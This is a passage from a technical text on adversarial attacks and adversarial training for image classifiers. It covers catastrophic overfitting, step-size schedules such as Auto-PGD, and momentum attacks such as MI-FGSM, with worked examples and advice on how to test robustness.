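If the rate has not fallen, the method takes the longest step it allows. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. However, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant and averages the ratio over earlier batches, so it sets one step length for the whole network instead of one per image. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that length.

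On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while three other single-step methods stayed below 2%. The length rule seems to matter more on these images than varying the steps, which Teymourian and colleagues emphasize. In their tests, removing the random draws lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the length rule lowered it to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10 the rule gave the maximum length almost throughout, so it can't explain why training stayed stable there.

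An overshoot can also leave the loss lower than it was before the step. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls training images for which this happens abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few of them appear before the collapse. Its remedy is a penalty that discourages them.

### When the training gradient stops pointing anywhere useful

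Thin regions explain why step length matters after the collapse, but the step's direction also becomes unreliable. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) compares the loss gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The average cosine between the two, which the paper calls gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is linear.

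They trained a ResNet-18 on plain FGSM examples at 8/255, and it collapsed around epoch 23. Within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0% and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradients at two nearby points were almost at right angles. The cosine between the changes made by FGSM and PGD fell just as sharply. PGD was therefore leaving the FGSM ray, as in the two-coordinate example, rather than stopping earlier along it.

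Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the same kind of run in finer detail. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD fell. Measuring robustness only once per epoch misses this warning.

Pan also found that a short iterated attack can be as misleading as FGSM. After the collapse, the network appeared to have 86% robust accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten steps broke it. Three steps of that size were too few to correct a bad first direction.

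This account suggests two remedies. One is to shorten the training step so that the gradient changes less along it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start in fast adversarial training helps for this reason. After the random move, the sign step and the clipping, the average squared change to a pixel is

α²/2 − α³/(6ε) + ε²/3

With the usual α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. They therefore trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 and no randomness, and reached 45.4% robust accuracy. The random start reached 45.6%, and FGSM steps of 8/255 reached 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping, which saves the network as it was before any collapse.

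According to an older explanation, the random start works by adding variety, because it creates training images inside the L-infinity box as well as at its corners. But when every ten-step PGD example was moved to a corner, the resulting network was as robust as one trained on ordinary PGD examples (50.6% against 50.5%), so training only on corners does not cause the collapse. The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but the network still collapsed at 10/255.

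The second remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that keeps gradient alignment high. It worked across the perturbation budgets that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried on CIFAR-10, up to 16/255. But training with it took 13.6 hours in Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, three to four times as long as choosing a step length for each image. The resulting model reached 30.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

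Kim and colleagues also report that GradAlign failed on Tiny ImageNet from epoch 67. By epoch 89 its distortion was zero, but its accuracy under PGD was close to zero too. They conclude that aligned gradients are not the fundamental cure. The result is weaker evidence against GradAlign than it looks, because the final network scored only 3.8% under FGSM. In catastrophic overfitting, a network usually stays robust to single steps, and this one did not. The case also shows a limit of the distortion measure, which leaves out every image on which a full FGSM step already fools the network. A network can therefore score zero simply because it is easy to fool.

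### Stronger noise and no clipping

de Jorge and colleagues dispute the idea that shorter changes are the key. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to 2ε to every pixel, takes an FGSM step of ε from the noisy image and doesn't clip the result. If the noise and the step are uncorrelated, the typical change to a pixel is about 1.5ε, longer than in either FGSM or fast adversarial training. Yet N-FGSM did not collapse in their main CIFAR-10 tests at any budget up to 16/255. It matched GradAlign's robustness at a third of the cost.

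They argue that clipping hurts because it can undo much of the FGSM step. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, the noise has raised a pixel by 6 and the FGSM step adds 8. Clipping cuts the total from 14 to 8, so only 2 levels of the step remain. This makes the change to the training image more like random noise and less like an attack.

These results can be reconciled with those of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, because noise and the FGSM step have different effects. The total change can be large if the loss stays nearly linear along the part that follows the gradient. Training on noisy images seems to smooth the loss, which allows a longer step. Consistent with this, de Jorge and colleagues found that with noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. Without noise, training collapsed at every step length they tried from ε upward.

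The right amount of noise still depends on the task. A larger network at 16/255 needed twice as much noise, and training on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, used a shorter step for the largest budgets. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger budgets, so taking more than one step does not guarantee stable training.

### Why a network would bend its boundary

All these remedies restore the training attack, but they don't explain why a network would learn a boundary that defeats it. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues tried to cause the collapse deliberately by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different one for each class. The pattern identifies the class perfectly, but an attacker can erase it if the pattern's strength β is within the attack budget.

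At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images was stable. It was also stable when the pattern's strength, β, was much smaller than the budget, because the network did not use the pattern. When β was much larger than the budget, training was stable because the pattern alone gave robust labels. The network collapsed when β was close to the budget, where a robust network has to combine the pattern with the ordinary content of the image.

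Their explanation is that combining the two kinds of information makes the network more nonlinear, until the loss curves so much that FGSM stops finding adversarial examples. Training then no longer pushes the network to be robust, and it goes back to relying on the pattern, which is easier to learn. In a run with β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the FGSM-trained network collapsed around epoch 8 and lost much of its accuracy on images without the pattern. The curvature of its loss ended up about 100 times that of a PGD-trained network.

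To test the explanation, they removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network had nothing to combine. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse in any setting they tried. This is convincing evidence for the explanation in the altered images, but the evidence for natural images is less direct. Filtering fine detail out of CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0% to 47.0% at 8/255, but at 16/255 accuracy stayed at 0%. Natural images may contain many such shortcuts, and fine detail probably supplies only some of them.

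In their tests on ImageNet-100 photographs with added patterns, some collapsed networks resisted multi-step PGD as well, and only AutoAttack exposed them. Testing with PGD alone can therefore miss a network's vulnerability, because even many small steps can fail to find an adversarial example if the loss is curved enough.

Later work supports the idea that the network switches to different features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen label. On their account, FGSM changes contain faint patterns specific to each class, and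 the network learns to predict the label from them. This would explain how accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy on unaltered ones.

Fine-tuning on unaltered images restored the collapsed networks only temporarily. Penalising weights far from their layer's average worked better. The comparison with backdoors fits the behaviour, but the patterns are hard to see directly. In the researchers' own plots, the sign patterns of different classes overlap almost completely after the collapse, whereas a simple trigger would keep them apart.

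Pan asks instead why training does not restore the lost robustness. He compared the weights of a collapsing network with a running average of its earlier weights, which remained robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back toward the average.

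The natural remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when combined with penalties that keep the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images close together. None of the four runs collapsed, whereas half the runs without resets did. But Pan took most of his measurements on plain FGSM training, where the resets fail because the average eventually drifts too. His measurements are therefore better evidence about the collapse than about why the remedy works with the penalties.

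*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents an alternative that needs less computation and avoids both noise and resets. It adapts the norm that shapes the single step, adding only about 2% to the computation of FGSM training. The best version, which does add noise and a consistency penalty, reaches 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

### Networks on which one step is enough

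In some networks, one gradient step provably suffices. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x), summed over k hidden units

The label is the sign of f(x), and ψ is the activation function. The weight vectors wᵢ are independent and Gaussian, with length about 1, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d coordinates and length √d.

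The proof uses the random signs aᵢ, which make the k terms mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k. Dividing by √k therefore gives an output whose typical size doesn't depend on the network's width. The gradient is a similar sum of vectors of length about 1, so its length is also roughly constant. The terms in the change in the gradient mostly cancel too, so for a smooth activation function, moving a distance R changes the gradient by only about R/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

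The attack therefore has to change the output by a constant amount, and the slope is constant over a long enough distance, so one step of constant length changes the output's sign. This step is tiny compared with the input's length of √d. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55, so a step of length 1 is less than 2% of the input's length.

Polyak and Tremba's condition for Newton's method also holds easily here. With |f| in place of the margin, its left side, β|f|/(2ζ²), is of order 1/√d and tends to zero as the input dimension d grows. ReLU networks have no finite β, so Bubeck and colleagues show instead that a short move switches only a few units on or off. In both cases, the theorem requires that the width not grow exponentially with d.

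Their experiments agree with the theorem even for quite small networks. They drew 100 random ReLU networks of each size and tried 100 random inputs on each network. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a step along the gradient changed the label every time. Deeper networks behaved the same way once they were large enough. They searched for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the label, so the experiments confirm that the direction works but don't test a step length fixed in advance. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider class of activation functions.

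Training adjusts all the weights to the same images, so they are no longer independent and their effects may no longer cancel. If the changes in all k units point the same way, the gradient changes √k times as much as it would with random signs, or 100 times as much for 10,000 units. The gradient can then turn long before the attack reaches the boundary. After catastrophic overfitting, a gradient alignment of 0.05 means that the gradient's direction changes almost completely within the budget.

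The theorem can still hold after training if the weights hardly move. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) considers two-layer ReLU networks of width m in which each unit's weights stay within a constant times 1/√m of their random starting values, a condition known as lazy training. It proves that one gradient step still changes the label with high probability, even after adversarial training, provided the weights stay that close. Such a network can therefore become robust only if its weights move further.

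The proof needs a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. With the constants set to 1, no width satisfies both limits unless d, the number of input values, is about 3 million or more, so we can conclude little about small images from the theorem itself. The experiments are more informative. Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values.

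## Setting the step size and when to reduce it

An iterated attack needs steps long enough to use its whole budget and short enough to settle near the best point it finds. A constant step size often does only one of these well, so many attacks start with long steps and shorten them along the way.

### When the steps are too short

A run of T sign steps of length α moves a pixel by at most Tα, and it moves that far only if the pixel's gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If one step in four goes the opposite way, the net move is Tα/2. If the sign is random at every step, the pixel makes a random walk and typically ends about α√T from where it started. The table gives these distances before projection.

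| Steps | Same sign throughout | Same sign on 3 steps of 4 | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of length ε/10 | ε | 0.5ε | 0.32ε |
| 100 of length ε/100 | ε | 0.5ε | 0.1ε |
| 20 of length ε/4 | 5ε | 2.5ε | 1.1ε |
| 100 of length ε/10 | 10ε | 5ε | ε |

Some attacks set the step size to α = ε/T to avoid clipping. With this rule, extra iterations never increase how far the attack can move, and pixels with unsteady gradients move less. The step sizes in the last two rows allow for some wasted movement.

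An attack with steps that are too short can look weaker than FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked small neural networks that detect phishing sites and network intrusions. They rescaled every input feature to a standard deviation of 1 and tested ten budgets from 0 to 0.30. Their PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, and six of the ten budgets were larger than that. On the phishing data, accuracy averaged over the budgets was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under FGSM, which uses the full budget in one step. On the intrusion data, the figures were 73.3% and 69.2%.

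A follow-up experiment that varied the step size showed that it had caused this odd result. A step of 0.01 would be reasonable for CIFAR-10 images, where it is about a third of the usual budget of 8/255, but it is only a thirtieth of a budget of 0.30. Writing the step size as a fraction of ε avoids this mistake.

### When the steps are too long

Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by 0.13, and the attack takes sign steps of 0.1. The change goes from 0 to 0.1 and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.1, never getting closer to the maximum than 0.03.

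Halving the step to 0.05 and continuing from 0.1 gives a cycle between 0.1 and 0.15, with a smallest error of 0.02. Halving it again to 0.025 and continuing from 0.15 gives a cycle between 0.125 and 0.15, with a smallest error of 0.005. In each cycle the maximum lies between two points that are one step apart, so the closer point is at most half a step from it.

Raw gradient steps can behave differently because they shrink near a smooth maximum. Close to a maximum at x*, a smooth loss is roughly quadratic:

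J(x) = J(x*) − λ(x − x*)²/2

Here λ is the curvature of the loss along this coordinate. The gradient is −λ(x − x*), so a raw step with step size η gives

xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηλ)(xₜ − x*)

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. Starting from an error of 1:

| ηλ | Factor | Error after 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

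In the second row, every step overshoots, but the attack converges because each overshoot is half as large as the one before. In the third row, the overshoots grow until projection stops them. The threshold between the two cases is ηλ = 2, where the input jumps back and forth between two points at the same distance from the maximum.

An image can change in thousands of directions with different curvatures, and the most curved direction limits the step size η. If the curvatures range from 1 to 100, η has to stay below 0.02. With η = 0.019, the error in the most curved direction shrinks tenfold in about 22 steps, but the error in the flattest direction takes about 120 steps to shrink as much.

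The same formula explains why sign steps cycle. On this quadratic, a sign step of length α is the same as a raw step with ηλ = α/|x − x*|. Far from the maximum, this ratio is small and the step reduces the error. Once the error is below α/2, the ratio exceeds 2 and the next step increases the error. In the example, the pixel at 0.1 has an error of 0.03 and a ratio of 3.3, so the next step increases the error to 0.07. The ratio is then 1.4, and the following step returns the error to 0.03.

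How much shorter steps help depends on the image. On a quadratic, the loss at a distance e from the maximum is λe²/2 below its peak, so halving e cuts this gap to a quarter. If the network misclassifies a wide area around the maximum, an attack that cycles inside that area still succeeds. Shorter steps change the result mainly for images where the highest loss within the budget is barely enough to change the label.

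### Cycles at the edge of the budget

The maximum may also lie outside the budget. Suppose an attack changes two pixels with a budget of 1 and steps of 0.5, and the loss is highest at (2, 0.1) and falls with distance from it. Starting from (0, 0), the attack moves to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (1, 0). After that, projection keeps the first pixel at 1 while the second alternates between 0 and 0.5, so the attack never reaches the best allowed point, (1, 0.1).

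In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that fixed-step PGD often ends in such cycles when it fails to fool the network. If the attack has no momentum or other memory, its next point depends only on the current one, so once it returns exactly to an earlier point, it must repeat the same path. Their method therefore stores a short fingerprint of every point and stops the attack when one recurs. This gives the same robust accuracy as the full run with up to 96% fewer iterations.

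In one of their examples, a robust CIFAR-10 network, the attack cycled between two points, and the cosine between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. If a fraction f of the signs differ, this cosine is 1 − 2f, so about 15% of the pixel values were reversing direction at each step. The other 85% kept the same sign, which is possible in a cycle only if those pixel values were already at the edge of their allowed range. A test for negative similarity between gradients, such as Durgule's, could miss such a cycle.

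Doldo and colleagues saw no cycles in the interior of the box. An interior cycle would require every one of the thousands of pixels to reverse direction, since any pixel with a steady gradient keeps moving until it reaches the edge. This is a more direct reason than the one they suggest, which is that most of the box's volume is near its edge.

Once a cycle is detected, the run will never succeed, but a run with another starting point or a shorter step might. Stopping early is most useful if the tester uses the saved iterations to try these. It can save many iterations, since Doldo and colleagues note that most successful attacks need fewer than ten, with a median of three on an undefended ImageNet network, while a common recommendation is to allow at least 1,000.

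### How Auto-PGD shortens its steps

If an attack reduces its step size too early, it may be unable to reach the perturbation limit ε. For example, if it starts with a step of ε/4 and halves it after every step, no pixel can move further than ε/2. The attack should therefore shorten its steps only when longer ones have stopped helping.

Auto-PGD (APGD) is the part of AutoAttack that sets the step size and determines when to reduce it. Croce and Hein designed it so that the user chooses only the number of iterations.

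The first step has length 2ε, the full width of the L-infinity box, so a single sign step can move a pixel from one edge to the other. Later updates also include a momentum term that carries over part of the previous move.

The attack reviews its step size only at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

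At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised it to avoid a reduction.
2. The attack did not reduce the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first misses. Suppose the loss rises for four steps, returns to its starting value on the fifth, and repeats this cycle. Then 80% of the steps raise the loss, although the attack makes no progress.

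After reducing the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps cover a smaller area, so it makes sense to start in the best area found.

If the attack halves its step at every checkpoint, a budget of 8 brightness levels gives this schedule:

| Iterations | Step size in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| 1–22 | 16 |
| 23–41 | 8 |
| 42–57 | 4 |
| 58–70 | 2 |
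| 71–80 | 1 |
| 81–87 | 0.5 |
| 88–93 | 0.25 |
| 94–99 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.0625 |

Without momentum, the last 20 iterations can change a pixel by less than 6 levels in total, so they only refine the perturbation already found.

The checkpoints scale with the number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its first step size until iteration 220. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raise the loss more slowly at first but end at a higher value. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 iterations is therefore a poor substitute for a run planned for 100.

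### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. The six were PGD with and without momentum, each at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This is a hard test for Auto-PGD because they picked the best fixed-step attack separately for each network after seeing the results.

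Auto-PGD improved modestly on the best fixed setting overall, ε/4 with momentum. It lowered mean robust accuracy by a further 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR.

Individual networks differ much more. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of six CIFAR-10 networks when the attack uses the cross-entropy loss. The networks are again named after the researchers who published them. The fixed-step columns are for PGD without momentum.

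| Network | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 | 44.04 |
| Shafahi | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 | 43.30 | 41.47 |
| Chan | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Kim and Wang | 59.16 | 58.24 | 51.29 | 54.80 | 34.22 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69 | 71.42 | 62.52 | 69.36 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.63 | 69.10 | 61.03 | 67.77 | 26.93 |

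A step of 2ε is the worst choice on the first three networks, as the theory of cycling suggests, but the best on the last three, where it beats Auto-PGD by 3.5 to 7 points. With the margin loss and DLR, a fixed step beat Auto-PGD by more than a point only where 2ε did better than the shorter steps.

Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so much that an attack makes no progress by following the local gradient. A sign step of 2ε sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between corners of the box. They call this an "informed random search". Auto-PGD starts in the same way but stops doing this as its steps get shorter.

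A large advantage for a step of 2ε suggests that the loss or the whole attack is wrong for the network, not that the network needs long steps. On the Wang and Zhang network, the step of 2ε left robust accuracy at 61.03%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 26.93%.

Doldo and colleagues, however, report that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse. They also report that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD usually comes within one percentage point of the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses. This is consistent with the results above, because Auto-PGD's advantage on ordinary adversarially trained networks is so small that a change of settings could reverse it.

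In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) attacked 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks with 100 iterations and no restarts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than a fixed step of ε/4 on all 15 networks, but the difference averaged only 0.23 points and was at most 0.52. They then kept the fixed step and switched the loss during the run from cross-entropy to the margin loss to DLR. This lowered robust accuracy by an average of 2.7 points relative to the fixed step with cross-entropy alone, about twelve times the reduction from Auto-PGD. A tester with a reasonable step size will usually gain more by trying another loss than by refining the schedule.

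### Pre-set and random schedules

Some attacks fix the step-size schedule in advance. Gowal and colleagues usually begin with Adam, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, which they cut tenfold halfway through the run and again after three quarters. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these step sizes are about 3.2ε, 0.32ε and 0.032ε, so the early steps cross the whole box and the last ones change each pixel by about a quarter of a brightness level. They stress that these values need tuning for each network.

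They also report that the common combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a constant step of about ε/10 was not the best choice for any network or data set they had tested over the previous year. This result applies to the optimiser, loss and step size together, so it doesn't show that ε/10 itself is a bad step size.

A smoother alternative follows a cosine curve from 2ε down to 0:

αₜ = ε(1 + cos(πt/T))

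The step size is ε halfway through the run and 0.29ε after three quarters. Antoniou and colleagues ran their attack, which alternates between losses, with this schedule and with one that cuts the step size tenfold twice. Both lowered robust accuracy on all 15 networks compared with a constant step size of ε/4, by an average of 0.15 points for the first schedule and 0.13 for the second. The largest reduction was 0.40 points. These schedules are simpler than Auto-PGD's and give gains of a similar size, though the comparison involves a different mix of losses.

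Random step sizes break cycles without shortening the average step. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the sign of each pixel's gradient by a new random number between 0 and 2a at every step. The average step size is a, but a pixel's value is very unlikely to move back by exactly the distance it just moved forward.

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 20 such steps left robust accuracy at 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 ordinary PGD steps. With 100 steps the figures were 45.20% and 45.29%, so the advantage nearly disappeared. Part of the gain at 20 steps may also come from a poorly chosen step size in the baseline, since Chiang and colleagues found that tuning the fixed step made ordinary PGD stronger too. On MNIST the advantage persisted, at 0.84 points after 100 steps and 0.91 after 500.

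Despite the newer proposals, researchers still use Auto-PGD, for example in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and constant steps of ε/4 like Durgule's.

### Steps that shrink with the gradient

In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain the instability of sign steps at the level of individual pixels. Like the 2025 study by Tao, Long and colleagues, they treat a sign step as a gradient step with a separate step size for each pixel, α/|g|, where g is the gradient at that pixel. With α = 0.1, this effective step size is 0.1 when the gradient is 1 and 10 when the gradient is 0.01. It therefore grows as the pixel approaches a maximum, where it should shrink.

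The paper's main evidence of a practical problem comes from transfer between networks. Adversarial images made on a ResNet-50, using iterated FGSM with a budget of 16 brightness levels, fooled a second network, Inception-v3, 37.1% of the time after 2 iterations but only 15.5% of the time after 20.

This drop was measured on a network the attack had no access to, so it is weak evidence about attacks with full access. With 10 iterations, the images fooled the ResNet-50 itself 99.7% of the time and Inception-v3 18.5% of the time.

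Tao and colleagues suggest that the attack overshoots or oscillates. This doesn't fit well with their step size of ε/T, which falls from 8 brightness levels with 2 iterations to 0.8 with 20, because shorter steps should make overshooting milder. A simpler possibility is that the images changed less. If a pixel's gradient changes sign at random, its typical total change falls from 0.71ε with 2 steps to 0.22ε with 20. In their supplement, they offer another explanation, that the later steps overfit by exploiting details peculiar to the ResNet-50. In that case the attack is still improving on the network it was built for. Running 20 iterations with a step of ε/2 would help to separate these explanations.

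Their remedy gives each pixel a multiplier that can only decrease. At each step, the new multiplier is the smaller of the old one and 1/|u|, where u is the pixel's accumulated gradient. The pixel then moves by α times the multiplier times u. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1 and u takes the values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The first step sets the multiplier to 0.25, where it stays. The pixel therefore moves by α, 0.5α, 0.25α and 0.125α, whereas sign steps would move it by α every time.

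As printed, the algorithm cannot work this way on real images. It divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries, and the gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 entries. After ten steps, u therefore averages less than 0.0001 in size, the multiplier stays at 1 for almost every pixel, and the image hardly changes. The experiments presumably scale the gradient differently, perhaps by the average of the absolute entries instead of their sum.

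Adding the multiplier to iterated FGSM with momentum raised transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, and to the older network VGG-16 from 59.4% to 67.2%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new attack used an α two to four times the baseline's. The researchers chose that factor by a search, and in their own test transfer rose with the factor up to about 2. Both attacks fooled the ResNet-50 on every image, so we can't tell from these results whether the method would help measure robustness.

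There is a convergence theorem for the new method. Assume that the loss is concave within the budget and that its gradient is bounded. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and the momentum weight also decays, then after T steps

J(x*) − J(x̄) ≤ C/√T

where x* is the best allowed point, x̄ is the average of all the points visited and C is a constant. Making the run four times as long halves the guaranteed gap.

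Tao and colleagues defend the concavity assumption by pointing out that the budget is small and that the loss is higher at an adversarial example than at the original image. Neither fact implies that the loss is concave, and it isn't concave even for a linear classifier.

The theorem also describes a somewhat different attack from the one in the experiments, which returns the last point instead of the average and keeps α constant. With the momentum settings in the experiments, C includes the square of a quantity that is about 1,000, so the bound is far too loose to be informative for a ten-step attack. The theorem supports the general idea of shrinking steps but doesn't give a tester a particular schedule.

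### Choosing a first step size and testing it

For an L-infinity attack with sign steps, a step size of ε/4 is a sensible first choice. It was the best fixed setting on average in Croce and Hein's comparison, and it is large enough to use the budget in runs of 20 or more iterations even when many steps cancel. For shorter runs of T iterations, ε/√T is a better minimum, or about ε/3 when T = 10. Both values are also reasonable starting points for normalised steps under an L2 budget.

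A tester can then check the choice as follows:

1. Confirm that the step size and the budget are in the same units as the network's input. Some networks expect pixel values from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 255, and others values rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.
2. Run the attack on a few hundred images from a single starting point. After every step, record the loss, the label and the share of pixels at the edge of the budget. Keep any misclassified image, even if the attack later moves away from it.
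3. Look at the images that the attack failed to fool. If the loss is still rising at the end, use longer steps or more of them. If the loss goes up and down without a new best value, return to the best point and halve the step.
4. Repeat the run with ε/10 and 2ε on the same images. With 200 images, each one is worth half a percentage point, so smaller differences need a larger sample. If ε/10 and ε/4 agree closely and 2ε is slightly worse, as on the Mądry network, the step size is probably adequate.
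5. If 2ε is clearly the best, change the loss before tuning the step size any further.
6. Switch to Auto-PGD or a cosine schedule for the full test set, and plan it for the number of iterations that will actually run.

Gowal and colleagues advise tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one restart, then using the remaining computation for as many restarts as possible. A tester can also combine the results from different step sizes by counting an image as robust only if every attack run failed on it. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so trying more step sizes can only tighten it. When comparing two networks, the tester should try the same range of step sizes on both, because otherwise the network attacked with less tuning will look more robust than it is.

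## Adding momentum

Iterated attacks waste many of their steps on gradients that change sign from one update to the next. Momentum reduces this waste by basing each step on a decaying sum of all the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ)

The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose influence. With μ = 0.9, the newest gradient has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. A gradient component that stays the same at every step builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size, while one that changes sign at every step settles at 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53 times its size.

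Zigzags across a narrow valley therefore fade while progress along it continues. In the earlier quadratic example with curvatures 1 and 100, steps without momentum at η = 0.019 need about 120 updates to shrink the error tenfold in the flattest direction. Momentum of μ = 0.8 with the same η reduces this to about 20 updates, and the most curved direction still takes fewer than 25.

### MI-FGSM step by step

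Dong and colleagues added momentum to iterated FGSM and called the result the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. For a budget of ε and T steps, it works as follows:

1. Set the step size to α = ε/T and the running sum g to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Divide this gradient by its L1 norm, so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1.
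4. Multiply g by μ and add the scaled gradient.
5. Move every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of its entry in g.
6. Return to step 2 until the attack has taken T steps.

The scaling in step 3 stops a few large gradients from dominating the sum. The cross-entropy gradient usually grows steeply as the image nears the boundary, so without scaling, the early gradients would contribute little.

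Because step 5 takes the sign, a tenfold build-up in g does not lengthen the step. Momentum changes only the direction, which at each pixel is the sign of a weighted sum of the gradients so far. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradient alternates between +6 and −4, in arbitrary units. Plain sign steps move the pixel back and forth. With μ = 0.9, the sum goes 6, 1.4, 7.3, 2.5 and stays positive, so the pixel moves in the same direction at every step.

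For an L2 budget, each step is α · g/‖g‖₂, which also has a fixed length. If the gradient has a steady component of 1 along a valley and an alternating component of 5 across it, a normalised step without momentum points 79° away from the valley's axis. With μ = 0.9, the angle eventually falls to about 15°, and each step moves almost five times as far along the valley.

### When old gradients mislead

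The accumulated gradient also delays necessary reversals. Suppose a pixel has an accumulated value of 1.2 when its gradient changes to −0.2 per step. With μ = 1, the sum falls to 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the pixel keeps moving in its old direction for five more updates. The sixth update brings the sum to zero, and the seventh reverses the pixel. In a ten-step attack with α = ε/10, half the steps therefore move the pixel in the wrong direction, by a total of ε/2. With μ = 0.9, the pixel reverses on the fifth update.

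Momentum can make an otherwise successful attack fail. In the earlier two-coordinate example with margin 1 − 0.5a − b², normalised steps of 0.25 cross the boundary on the tenth step because they follow the gradient as it turns. With momentum of μ = 1, the margin is still 0.23 after ten steps, and the attack needs about 26 steps to cross.

Momentum also doesn't stop sign steps from cycling. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss peaks at 0.13 and each step is 0.1, plain sign steps alternate between 0.1 and 0.2. If the loss is quadratic, adding momentum with μ = 1 takes the pixel to 0.3 and then back to 0.

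Doldo and colleagues mention that momentum could prevent the exact cycles their early-stopping method detects. In this example, momentum replaces a short cycle with a wider oscillation. It also invalidates their method, which works only for attacks without memory.

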